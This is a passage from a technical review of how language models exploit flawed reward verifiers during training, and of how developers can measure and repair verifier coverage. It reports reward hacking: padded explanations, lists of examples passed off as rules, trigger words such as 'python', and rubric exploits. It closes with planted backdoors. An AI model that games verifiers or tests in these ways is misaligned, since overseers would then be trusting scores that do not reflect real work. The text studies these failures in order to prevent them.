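| LLM judge | Has a language model identify the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

### Padding and other results

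With the sufficiency reward, the verifier's score rose to 0.940 on the held-out cases while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to add irrelevant features to its explanations. Late in training, it cited eight features to explain why the gatekeeper had blocked an intern's email, but only three of them mattered. The sufficiency verifier scored this explanation 1.00, but the explanation's true score was 0.55 because its recall was 1 and its precision was 3/8.

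In the two sufficiency runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. The explanations became slightly shorter, so a length limit would not have caught the padding. The recall-only verifier, which also ignores surplus features, had the same effect. Its score reached 0.974 while the true score fell to 0.692.

The outcome-only reward failed for a different reason. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually got the same reward. This made every advantage zero on 137 of the 150 steps, and the model learned nothing from those steps. Its explanations got slightly worse even though they scored perfectly on the verifier.

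Verifiers that gave the wrong scores but ranked explanations well did little harm. The outdated verifier's scores were far too low, but subtracting the same amount from every score in a group doesn't change the advantages. The LLM judge was also nearly harmless in the one run that used it, with a true score of 0.865 against an average of 0.871 for the exact reward. But the judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited, which is much easier than giving an overall mark. The exact formula for precision and recall then turned those features into a score.

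### Predicting the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues asked whether a developer could spot a dangerous verifier before training. They audited each verifier on explanations they had written themselves, so they knew the true scores. They wrote six explanations for each of 60 contexts: one was faithful, one gave half of a reason, one cited every feature, one stated only the decision, one stated the wrong decision, and one cited only irrelevant features. The audit measures selection error, which is the probability that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations with different true scores, with ties counted as half. It also records whether the verifier scores explanations above their true quality on average (optimistic) or below it (pessimistic).

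The researchers summarised the first round of training with the formula

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here damage is the loss in true score compared with the exact reward, s is the selection error, and u is the share of steps on which the scores in a group differed, allowing the model to learn. The best value of β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking that reached the model. A likely reason is that an optimistic verifier rewards a particular bad habit, which the model can adopt, while a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good work.

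In that first round, the difference depends on the adjustment for u. The sufficiency verifier and 15% noise had similar selection errors and did similar total damage, 0.20 and 0.23 against 0.19 and 0.22. But only 55% to 66% of the steps in the sufficiency runs contributed to that damage, because on the others every explanation got the same score. The researchers measured the selection errors in the table after this first round, in an audit on the training gatekeepers, so only the later runs test the audit's predictions.

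For the later runs, Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training code in another framework and varied the model, the initial fine-tuning, the numerical precision and the number of trained parameters. In all ten new runs, the sufficiency reward did damage and the model cited more features. The damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage, by a factor of 3.2, although the uncertainty interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5. This time the difference was visible without the adjustment. With a matched setup, the damage was 0.083 and 0.093 for the sufficiency reward, compared with 0.018 and 0.012 for 15% noise.

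The size of the damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the first round but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new runs. None of the explanations tested, including the number of trained parameters, numerical precision and longer training, accounted for the difference. For one model, Phi-3.5-mini, more initial fine-tuning raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, which suggests that a model has to be fairly good at a task before it can exploit the verifier. The audit can therefore identify a verifier that is likely to do harm, but it can't predict how much.

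Even the true score can hide padding on a different task. When the researchers asked the padded model to explain decisions by five real access policies, it had the highest F1 of the six models they compared, at 0.779. Its recall was 0.965, because it cited almost everything, and its precision was 0.702, about the lowest of the six. Some of these policies have only three features, so citing every feature lowers precision only a little. Reporting precision and recall separately would reveal the padding.

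### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

Besides padding its explanations, a model can learn to leave out what the task asks for. In the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues, some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of stating a rule, which was revealed by renaming the trains and cars.

An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed copy. This isomorphic test needs only the model's final answer, so it works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning are hidden. It also catches answers that look like rules but are really lists. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has any of several cars, but it identified the cars by name.

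On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-mini gave no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The share of puzzles it solved properly also rose, from about 55% to 68% and then 80%, so most of the extra effort went into finding real rules. The hardest quarter of the puzzles accounted for 70% of the high-effort shortcuts. The larger GPT-5 gave only four shortcuts in all, and the smaller GPT-5-nano gave 368. Stronger models have since replaced these 2025 models, so the counts don't describe current systems.

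Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because they found none in models trained without it. This comparison is weak by itself, because they had to guess how OpenAI had trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR gave no shortcuts either. Olmo 3.1, which had the same setup but more RLVR, gave 13 shortcuts.

A controlled experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the isomorphic verifier. Throughout training, they scored both copies with both verifiers, with a maximum reward of 10. For the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until around step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5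 points. For the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. Since only the verifier differed, the ordinary verifier appears to have caused the shortcuts, although each verifier was used in only one training run.

Renaming lets the verifier check one more property, but it doesn't guarantee a general rule. A model could still list each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths, and that list would pass after the renaming.

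### Weak tests that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested the same concern on ordinary programming tasks, with tests that developers use. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, comes with an average of 3.1 tests per task. An extended version, MBPP+, adds an average of 105.4. The study trained one group of models on the original tests and another on the extra ones, keeping everything else the same, including the tasks and the number of steps. Its main questions and criteria were preregistered, meaning they were fixed before the results were known.

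The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 250 training tasks, 400 steps and five runs per group. On 292 held-out tasks, the models trained on the original tests finished 0.20 percentage points behind. The upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit the study had set in advance for a harmless result.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Only about half (47.57%) of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were really wrong. Many of the others failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The uncertainty interval for the 47.57% estimate is wide, from 36% to 61%, because many of the programs came from the same few tasks.

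The share of these false acceptances among rewarded programs barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. It should have grown if the models had been learning to exploit the weak tests. The study also sampled programs from untrained models on tasks with persistent errors, and in 9 of 11 cases the characteristic wrong output already appeared. Training seems to have kept rewarding mistakes the models already made, without teaching them new ones.

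This made it possible to predict where the false acceptances would occur. Before training, the study drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model. Of the programs that passed a task's original tests, the share that failed the extra ones was the task's "leakiness". Leakiness had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of false acceptances during training. On the tasks that this audit flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Sixteen programs are too few to find every weak test, and programs written during training exposed 74 more leaky tasks. But the problem was concentrated enough that repairing the tests for 18 tasks would have removed about half of the false acceptances.

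Two other small models gave similar results on the training tasks, and new 800-step runs again showed no growth. For one of those two models, however, the test could easily have missed a modest increase. Weak tests also had little improvement to undermine, since both groups of Qwen models gained less than three points on the held-out tasks. The result is good evidence that these tests did little harm to these models in a short training run. It is much weaker evidence about large models or long programs, where many more features can fail to work together.

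### Random and systematic errors

Some earlier work had suggested that verifier errors do little harm in general. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this mathematically with the quantity

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If J is above zero, the verifier's errors slow learning but don't change the final result, whereas if J is below zero, the model ends up giving wrong answers. A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.55 (0.95 minus 0.40), so by this analysis training against it should still work.

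Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP. With probability p, they reversed every test result for a group of programs. The model scored 89.0% when trained without these errors. Its score stayed within one percentage point of that with p up to 20%, was about two points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40% or more. Each level had only a few runs, and the true loss at 20% could have been nearly three points.

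The algebra behind this is simple. Reversing every reward in a group changes each advantage A to −A. On average, the model therefore gets

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

In the earlier example of eight programs, the two that passed had an advantage of +1.73. If p is 20%, they get +1.73 80% of the time and −1.73 the other 20%, for an average of +1.04. The signal is weaker but still has the right sign, because the errors are drawn afresh each time and partly cancel out. If a test always accepts the same wrong program, the errors don't cancel, and Plesner and colleagues note that their experiments do not model such persistent errors. Even their error-free runs used only MBPP's original tests for both training and scoring, so most of the wrong programs in the previous study would have gone undetected.

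They also replaced the test runner with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge worked nearly as well as training with real tests, with a peak score of 87.1% compared with 90.0%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell, while the reward from the judge kept rising. They did only one run with each judge, but this divergence looks more like the model exploiting the judge than random noise.

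In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier that was perfect except for one deliberate flaw. The table gives the share of new problems each model solved in one attempt after training. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.

| The verifier wrongly accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
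|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With random errors, the models improved more slowly but ended up nearly as good. With near misses or "Certainly", they improved for a while and then stopped. Once every answer began with "Certainly", every answer got the full reward, so there was nothing left to learn from. With "python", the models almost completely lost the ability to do the task. They wrote Python code, which they couldn't run, and made up the result, rather than just inserting the word into a normal solution.

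The verifier with the "python" flaw accepts every right answer, so its J cannot fall below zero. Training still collapsed because the model could choose answers that trigger the error, whereas the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* treats errors as independent of what the answer looks like. At the start of training, an ordinary answer was right about a fifth of the time and so earned about 0.2 on average, while an answer containing "python" always earned 1.

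To find out which flaws cause a plateau and which cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases. They measured how often the untrained model used each phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Rewarding phrases found in better answers led to a plateau. Rewarding phrases found in worse answers led to a collapse if the phrase was common, while rarer ones faded away. Answers containing "reason step by" or "let me verify" were both slightly worse than average, by about the same amount. "Reason step by" was in 12.8% of the model's initial answers, and rewarding it left the model solving only 2% of problems. "Let me verify" was in 5.9%, and rewarding it left the model solving 89%.

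A model therefore has to be able to trigger a flaw to exploit it. One model that had already been trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" in this task, so the "python" flaw had no effect on it. A verifier that accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths mostly slowed training, because the models had trouble writing answers of an exact length. The flaw also has to work reliably. When "python" triggered a false acceptance only half the time, the models stopped using it and learned almost normally.

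The initial error rate is a poor predictor of these outcomes. Training plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. Accepting them on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that could pass but produced worse results, probably because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues saw the same patterns when they repeated the main experiments with a larger, 32-billion-parameter model.

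### Why the experiments disagree

Random errors explain only part of the disagreement. The false acceptances in the MBPP study were persistent, yet the weak tests did little harm. One likely reason is that each false acceptance was specific to one task. A wrong program that passes three tests for sorting a list doesn't help with counting vowels, so the model would have to learn a separate mistake for each task. By contrast, padding works on every gatekeeper decision and a list of names works on every train puzzle, so a model can learn either trick once and reuse it.

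The tricks were also easier than the real task. A model can cite nearly every feature without working out which ones matter, and it can list the trains without finding the rule. The wrong programs in the MBPP study, by contrast, looked like honest attempts and earned the same reward as right ones, so there was little reason for training to favor the wrong ones.

The length of training also matters, though it is hard to compare across experiments. Helff and colleagues would have seen no gap if they had stopped at step 200, so a short run without exploitation is weak evidence about a longer one. Short runs and small models also offer little protection if the trick is easy to find. The model with the sufficiency reward learned to pad its explanations in only 150 steps, and Egashira and colleagues saw a collapse in a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

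### Rewards from rubrics

Many tasks, such as answering medical questions, have no tests to run. Developers often use a rubric instead, which is a list of criteria written for each question. A language model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions in this way. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had a panel of three frontier models check the verifiers' decisions. At regular intervals, they measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

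With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. With the strong verifier, it ranged from 15% to 28%, with no upward trend. The panel can make mistakes, so these are not exact error rates, but results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with the weak verifier scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving.

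Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by what had gone wrong:

- In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion. For example, a criterion might require both a drug's dose and its main side effect, and the response might give only the dose.
- In 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something the response only implied, or for a claim without the required reason or qualification.
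- In 29.4%, the response was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea, but did not make the specific point.

The first two groups are omissions, which together make up about 70% of the cases. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Those proportions also hardly changed during training, so the model seems to have exploited the same few weaknesses more and more often.

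The panel is too expensive to consult throughout training, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the model itself. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same responses without it. This difference shrank while the model was learning what the rubric asked for. With the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking around the time the panel's scores stopped improving, even though the training reward kept rising.

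A better verifier doesn't help with faults that the rubric omits. Even after training with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of its gains came from criteria that require something to be present, and a model can meet more of those by making more claims. The result resembles the padded explanations of gatekeeper decisions, except that here the surplus claims can also be false.

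Other researchers are studying how to detect or prevent this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds known biases to a judge so that researchers can see when a model begins to exploit them. Typical exploits in this kind of training include flattery, self-praise and excessive length. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. Its example is a model that starts every answer with a bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the answer contains. If that criterion is sometimes missing, the habit earns less reward. But this method doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks, so a model could still gain by making false claims if no criterion covers accuracy.

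## How can a verifier's coverage be measured?

Training can turn a verifier's rare mistakes into common ones, so developers have good reason to measure beforehand how much it misses. One useful measure is coverage, the share of possible failures that a check would catch. A coverage figure means little without a stated set of failures and a stated way of drawing test cases. For example, random lists expose a sorting program that drops repeated values more often when the numbers come from a narrow range, because repeats are then more likely.

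Let pᵢ be the probability that one random case exposes failure i. With n independent cases, the expected coverage is

coverage = average over all i of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a single test case has a 70%, 10%, 0.1% and 0% chance, respectively, of exposing each of four failures. A verifier that tries three independent cases catches 31% of the failures on average, and one that tries a hundred catches 52%. Coverage can't exceed 75% however many cases the verifier tries, because the fourth failure violates a property it doesn't check.

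In practice, nobody has a complete list of failures or knows their probabilities. Researchers can plant failures and count how many the verifier catches, or use the failures they found to estimate how many they missed.

### Why running every line is not enough

Programmers often use "coverage" to mean the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Coverage can be 100% even when the tests miss an obvious fault. In Python, a faulty sort that drops repeats can be a single line, `return sorted(set(items))`, which removes repeats by turning the list into a set, then sorts it. Any test of the sort runs that line, but a test with the input 3, 1, 2 passes because the input has no repeats. A test can also run a line without checking the result.

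The number of tests is no better as a measure of coverage, because any number of tests will miss this fault unless one of them uses a list with a repeated item.

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) had ten configurations of language models write tests for 100 pieces of Python code, using four prompts. Among the tests that ran successfully, line coverage was close to 100% for every combination of model and prompt, so it could not show which tests were better. When the researchers planted small faults in the code, the tests missed 4% to 10% of them, depending on the model. They also cite a small comparison of tests written by people and by GPT-4o. Each set ran over 80% of the code, but the human tests caught significantly more faults.

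### Planting known faults

The planted faults in that study come from mutation testing, a method that DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) proposed in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) describes the steps:

1. Choose some kinds of small change, such as replacing < with <= or deleting a statement.
2. Make many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one such change.
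3. Run the tests on the original and on every mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them gives a different result.

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Researchers try to exclude mutants that behave the same as the original program on every input, but no algorithm can identify all of these equivalent mutants.

The same steps can measure a verifier for sorting programs. Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half, and merges the halves by repeatedly copying the smaller of the two front numbers. If the front numbers are equal, this version copies both. The table shows which of four mutants each of three verifiers would catch. The first verifier checks only that the output is in order. The other two compare the output with the correct sorted list, but only the third has a test input with a repeated number.

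| Planted fault | Order only | Exact match, no repeats | Exact match, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the larger number first | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Loses what is left when one half runs out | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Returns an empty list | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Copies only one of two equal numbers | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Mutation score | 25% | 75% | 100% |

A fifth mutant might copy the right-hand number first when two are equal. This doesn't change the output for a list of plain numbers, so the mutant is equivalent to the original program and doesn't count.

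Running the surviving mutants on more inputs helps separate unsampled cases from unchecked properties. The second verifier will catch the dropped repeats once the inputs include a list with a repeated number, but the first will never catch them. The third verifier's 100% applies only to these four faults, and it might still accept a program that fails on lists of more than a thousand numbers.

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions about how planted faults relate to real ones. The first is the coupling effect, DeMillo and colleagues' observation that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, by Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, also assumes that the programmer is competent, so a wrong program is close to a right one. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) reports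 that mutation scores track a test suite's ability to find faults better than code coverage does. But according to *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018), detection of real faults improves significantly only at high mutation scores, so raising a low score to a middling one may achieve little.

The second assumption is doubtful for a model trained against a verifier. The C compiler that looked up memorised outputs was nothing like a correct compiler with one small mistake. A developer measuring coverage for training should therefore plant shortcuts, such as lookup tables, padding and answers that only mention the right topic, as well as small mistakes.

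Mutation testing also compares each mutant with the original program, which may itself be wrong. *Fault-Based Testing* gives the example of a program that converts line endings between operating systems. The paper explains that one mutant unexpectedly survived a test because the mutant and the original failed it in the same way. One of the paper's authors had been using the original program regularly and believed it was correct.

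### Planted faults in labels, proofs and arguments

If researchers have a good submission of any kind, they can plant faults in it. The missing-labels and extra-labels tests do this for neuron labels, and the selection-error audit did it for explanations of gatekeeper decisions.

For a proof, the most important changes are deletions and additions. The six-step proof that n² + n is always even could have three mutants: one without the odd case, one with seven true but useless remarks added, and one with a false equation. A grader that checks only whether each step is correct would catch only the third. Proofs can have equivalent mutants too, because deleting a redundant remark leaves the proof complete.

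To measure coverage for arguments, researchers can give two debaters a text that contains a decisive fact and instruct one of them to omit it. Coverage is the share of debates in which the other debater raises the fact and the judge takes it into account. To measure coverage of overbroad claims, researchers could instead instruct a debater to claim slightly more than the text supports.

It is best to report coverage separately for each kind of fault, because a high overall figure can hide poor coverage of a less common kind. If 90 of 100 planted faults are false statements and ten are missing cases, a grader that catches 95% of the false statements but only 10% of the missing cases still has an overall coverage of 86.5%.

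Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors a verifier has missed. Suppose researchers plant 20 errors in a collection of proofs, and a grader finds 15 of them along with 30 real errors. If the grader is as likely to find a real error as a planted one, it has found about 75% of the real errors, so there are about 40 in total and it has missed about 10. If it is only half as likely to find a real error, there are about 80 in total and it has missed about 50. *Fault-Based Testing* calls the assumptions behind such estimates troubling but considers the estimates better than a guess.

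### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Fuzzing runs software on many automatically generated inputs to find bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers. In the leakiness audit and the renamed train puzzles, the wrong submissions came from a model. Ray's program instead generates them by altering answers in known ways, so it needs no model and there is a record of which answers are wrong.

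Ray wrote pairs of verifiers for arithmetic answers, short Python programs and tool calls (structured requests for another program to do something, such as send an email). One verifier in each pair had deliberate but realistic bugs, and the other was strict. For instance, the buggy arithmetic verifier accepted an answer if the first number in it was right, even if the final answer was wrong. Both verifiers in a pair judged the same generated answers, in ten runs with different random samples. Any answer that only the buggy verifier accepts points directly to something that needs fixing.

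The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict verifiers accepted none. These figures don't estimate how often real verifiers make mistakes, because Ray planted the bugs, chose wrong answers that would trigger the bugs, and built the strict verifiers to reject those answers.

The step-by-step results are more useful to a developer. The table shows how many of 500 wrong tool calls passed as Ray added checks one at a time.

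| Latest check added | Wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| The tool is the right one | 374 |
| The values are right | 187 |
| There are no extra fields | 124 |
| No field occurs twice | 62 |
| The reply contains nothing but the call | 0 |

For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the number accepted from 100 of 120 to 28. Rejecting contradictory final answers then removed none, and a stricter tolerance for rounding removed the remaining 28. The number each check removed may depend on the order in which Ray added the checks.

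Ray also ran some of the generated answers through existing open-source verifiers. One called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong arithmetic answers. All ten contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on the rules of the task. A verifier based on the SymPy mathematics library accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A report on fuzzing should therefore state how many answers the verifier could read as well as how many it accepted.

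In 94 of 100 searches, a program that tried answers from a fixed collection needed at most two tries to find a wrong answer that the buggy arithmetic verifier accepted. It never needed more than four. When a simple learning program chose among the answers to maximise its reward, its average reward from the buggy verifier reached 0.97, but only 17% of its answers satisfied the strict verifier. Ray didn't train a language model, which would have to come up with the wrong answers itself.

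### Estimating what nobody has seen

Fuzzing and planted faults can reveal only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of. People can also examine a random sample of real submissions to estimate how much the verifier has missed.

The simplest case is a sample with no failures. Earlier, the chance that n independent draws all miss a failure of probability p was (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

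(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if auditors examine 300 randomly chosen submissions that a verifier accepted and find none wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted submissions are wrong. If the true rate were 1% or more, a clean sample of that size would occur less than 5% of the time. But if the verifier accepts a million submissions during training, up to 10,000 of them could still be wrong.

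The rule assumes that the auditors would recognise any failure in their sample. If they notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If they miss the same failures as the verifier, for instance because they also check only whether each step of a proof is correct, finding no failures in the sample gives no bound on how often proofs omit cases.

When a sample does contain failures, the rare ones show how much is still undiscovered. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows this idea from ecologists, who estimate how many species of insect live in a forest from the ones they have caught. In software testing, a "species" can be a path through the program, a crash or a kind of mistake. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next draw belongs to a new species is

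U ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. To see why, imagine that each of the n draws in turn had come last. It would have been new at that point only if no other draw belonged to the same species, which is true of f₁ of the draws.

Suppose auditors read 500 sorting programs and find that 460 are correct, 22 drop repeats, 13 mishandle negative numbers, and five each have a fault found in no other program. The estimated probability that the next program has a new kind of fault is 5/500, or 1%. This estimate is only approximate, since it would be zero if the five had all shared one fault.

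Böhme tested such estimates by fuzzing six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on earlier results. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes two further uses. If testers have seen no errors, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes one, because the first error would be a new species. If each species is a mutant that the tests kill, the same statistics can estimate how many mutants further testing could kill, which helps with the problem of equivalent mutants.

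The Good-Turing estimate also depends on what the auditors can recognise. If none of them checks for speed, a slow program counts as correct, and f₁ stays the same however many programs are slow.

A third method, capture-recapture, uses two independent reviewers. If reviewer A finds a flaws, reviewer B finds b, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / m

For example, suppose verifier A finds 20 flaws in a set of proofs, verifier B finds 15, and they have 10 in common. B found half of the flaws A found, so B probably found about half of all flaws, which makes the total about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain.

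If the set also contains 30 missing cases that neither reviewer looks for, the estimate is still 30, but the true number is 60. Two copies of the same model are likely to have this problem. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers specialise. If A looks mainly for omissions and B for false statements, they might share only two flaws, and the estimate would rise to 150. Invented flaws can inflate the estimate too, so someone has to remove them first.

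All three methods are less reliable when a model has trained against the check, because training removes the failures that the check can find and may leave those it can't. A developer would then expect a clean sample whether the model had improved or had only learned to satisfy the verifier. Good-Turing can be especially misleading. If every explanation has the same padding and the auditors don't count padding as a fault, f₁ is zero and the sample looks complete. Capture-recapture has a similar weakness. If the only flaws left are a few that both reviewers notice and many that neither does, the reviewers' perfect agreement suggests that they have found every flaw.

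Training also changes which submissions the model writes. A trick that appears in one of every 10,000 submissions before training has a 97% chance of being absent from a sample of 300, but training could make it appear in most submissions. An estimate made before training therefore doesn't apply afterwards, and developers need to draw new samples as training goes on.

### Choosing which inputs people should label

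Random samples are also inefficient when the relevant cases are rare. To measure how well a label fits a neuron in an image model, researchers need to know which images show the concept it names. Labelling all 50,000 images in a standard dataset costs about $600 for each neuron and label, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026). A small random sample is cheaper but may include no images of the concept.

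Their solution is importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then gives them less weight. A cheap model called SigLIP first guesses how well each image fits the label. The best images to sample are those that contribute most to the correlation between the neuron and the label, so the probability of drawing image i is

q(i) ∝ |activation × SigLIP's guess|

with both quantities measured relative to their averages. One draw in five ignores this formula and picks any image with equal probability. If p(i) is the probability of drawing an image in an ordinary random sample, each result then gets a weight of p(i)/q(i), which cancels the oversampling on average.

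In a simplified example, SigLIP flags 100 of 10,000 images as likely to show a flamingo. Researchers draw 100 times from the flagged images and 100 times from the rest, then ask people which ones show a flamingo. Each flagged draw has a weight of 0.02, and each of the others 1.98. If 80 of the flagged draws and none of the others show a flamingo, the estimated share of flamingos in the dataset is 80 × 0.02 / 200, or 0.8%. An ordinary random sample of 200 would contain only one or two flamingos on average.

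If SigLIP often fails to recognise flamingos, the estimate becomes unstable. A single flamingo among the unflagged draws would raise the estimate from 0.8% to 1.8%. Sampling some images without regard to SigLIP's guess gives the researchers a chance of finding such mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), found that sampling by the neuron's activation alone was less efficient but still much better than uniform sampling, so it is an option if no suitable model is available.

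Importance sampling cut the number of images needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 13. Allowing for mistakes by the human raters, who were wrong about 23% of the time, saved a further factor of three. If only 5% of images show a concept and two of three raters say that an image does, the probability that they are right is 15%, yet a majority vote would treat the concept as present. Together, the two methods reduced the cost of testing 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels from about $90,000 to $2,160. Even the best labelling method had an average correlation of about 0.2.

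### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that developers can't, in general, detect a verifier's mistakes from training records, even if they keep every prompt, answer, reward, gradient and version of the model. Detecting mistakes this way would have saved money on human labels.

The proof compares two situations with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which some are wrong. The model gets the same rewards in both, so training produces the same distribution of records. An alarm based only on the record must therefore go off equally often in both. If it detects wrong answers 90% of the time, it also raises a false alarm 90% of the time when every accepted answer is right.

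Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. If the verifier accepts answers A and B, its record is the same whether A is right and B is wrong or the other way round. So no adjustment to training based only on that record can be guaranteed to make wrong answers rarer without making right ones rarer too.

Despite this result, a person may still notice mistakes by reading the answers, because they can recognise a wrong program using knowledge that the verifier didn't provide. Warning signs such as the one in the rubric experiments can also be useful, but a developer needs some correctness labels to find out whether they work.

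Moya and colleagues get these labels from audits, which establish whether particular accepted answers are right. Adjusting the model's parameters to make the wrong answers found in an audit less likely can also suppress right answers, because both depend on the same parameters.

Let g be the direction in parameter space that increases the verifier's reward fastest, and h the direction that most increases the probability of wrong accepted answers. The method, called projected audit correction, removes the part of h that lies along g and pushes the model against what is left:

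correction = −λ × (h − its component along g)

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. Because the correction is perpendicular to g, a small step along it leaves the total probability of acceptance unchanged. If the verifier accepts every right answer, any probability that wrong answers lose therefore goes to right ones.

For example, if g = (3, 0) and h = (2, 1), the direction that most increases right answers is g − h = (1, −1). The table shows how fast each probability changes, in arbitrary units, with λ = 7.

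| Update | Wrong answers | Right answers | All accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | +6 | +3 | +9 |
| Reward and −λh | −29 | −4 | −33 |
| Reward and projected correction | −1 | +10 | +9 |

With λ below 6, the projected correction would slow the growth of wrong answers without reversing it.

The researchers tested this on a small Qwen model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples of right answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 20 rounds.

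Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were right. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% were right, and with audits of a random quarter of them, 95.2% were right.

A quarter may have been enough because all the wrong answers used the same trick, so suppressing some would suppress the others. When mistakes differ from task to task, as in the MBPP experiment, auditing one would probably reveal less about the rest. The mathematical guarantee also requires correct labels and audits that cover all the wrong answers the model gives. An auditor with the verifier's blind spot would label the same wrong answers as right, so the correction would not affect them.

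### Faults that no efficient test can find

Audits and random samples can expose failures that occur reasonably often. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest developer can hide a failure that these methods will almost certainly miss.

In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides who gets a loan. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has added a backdoor that lets it get any rejected application approved by making a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the requested amount. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

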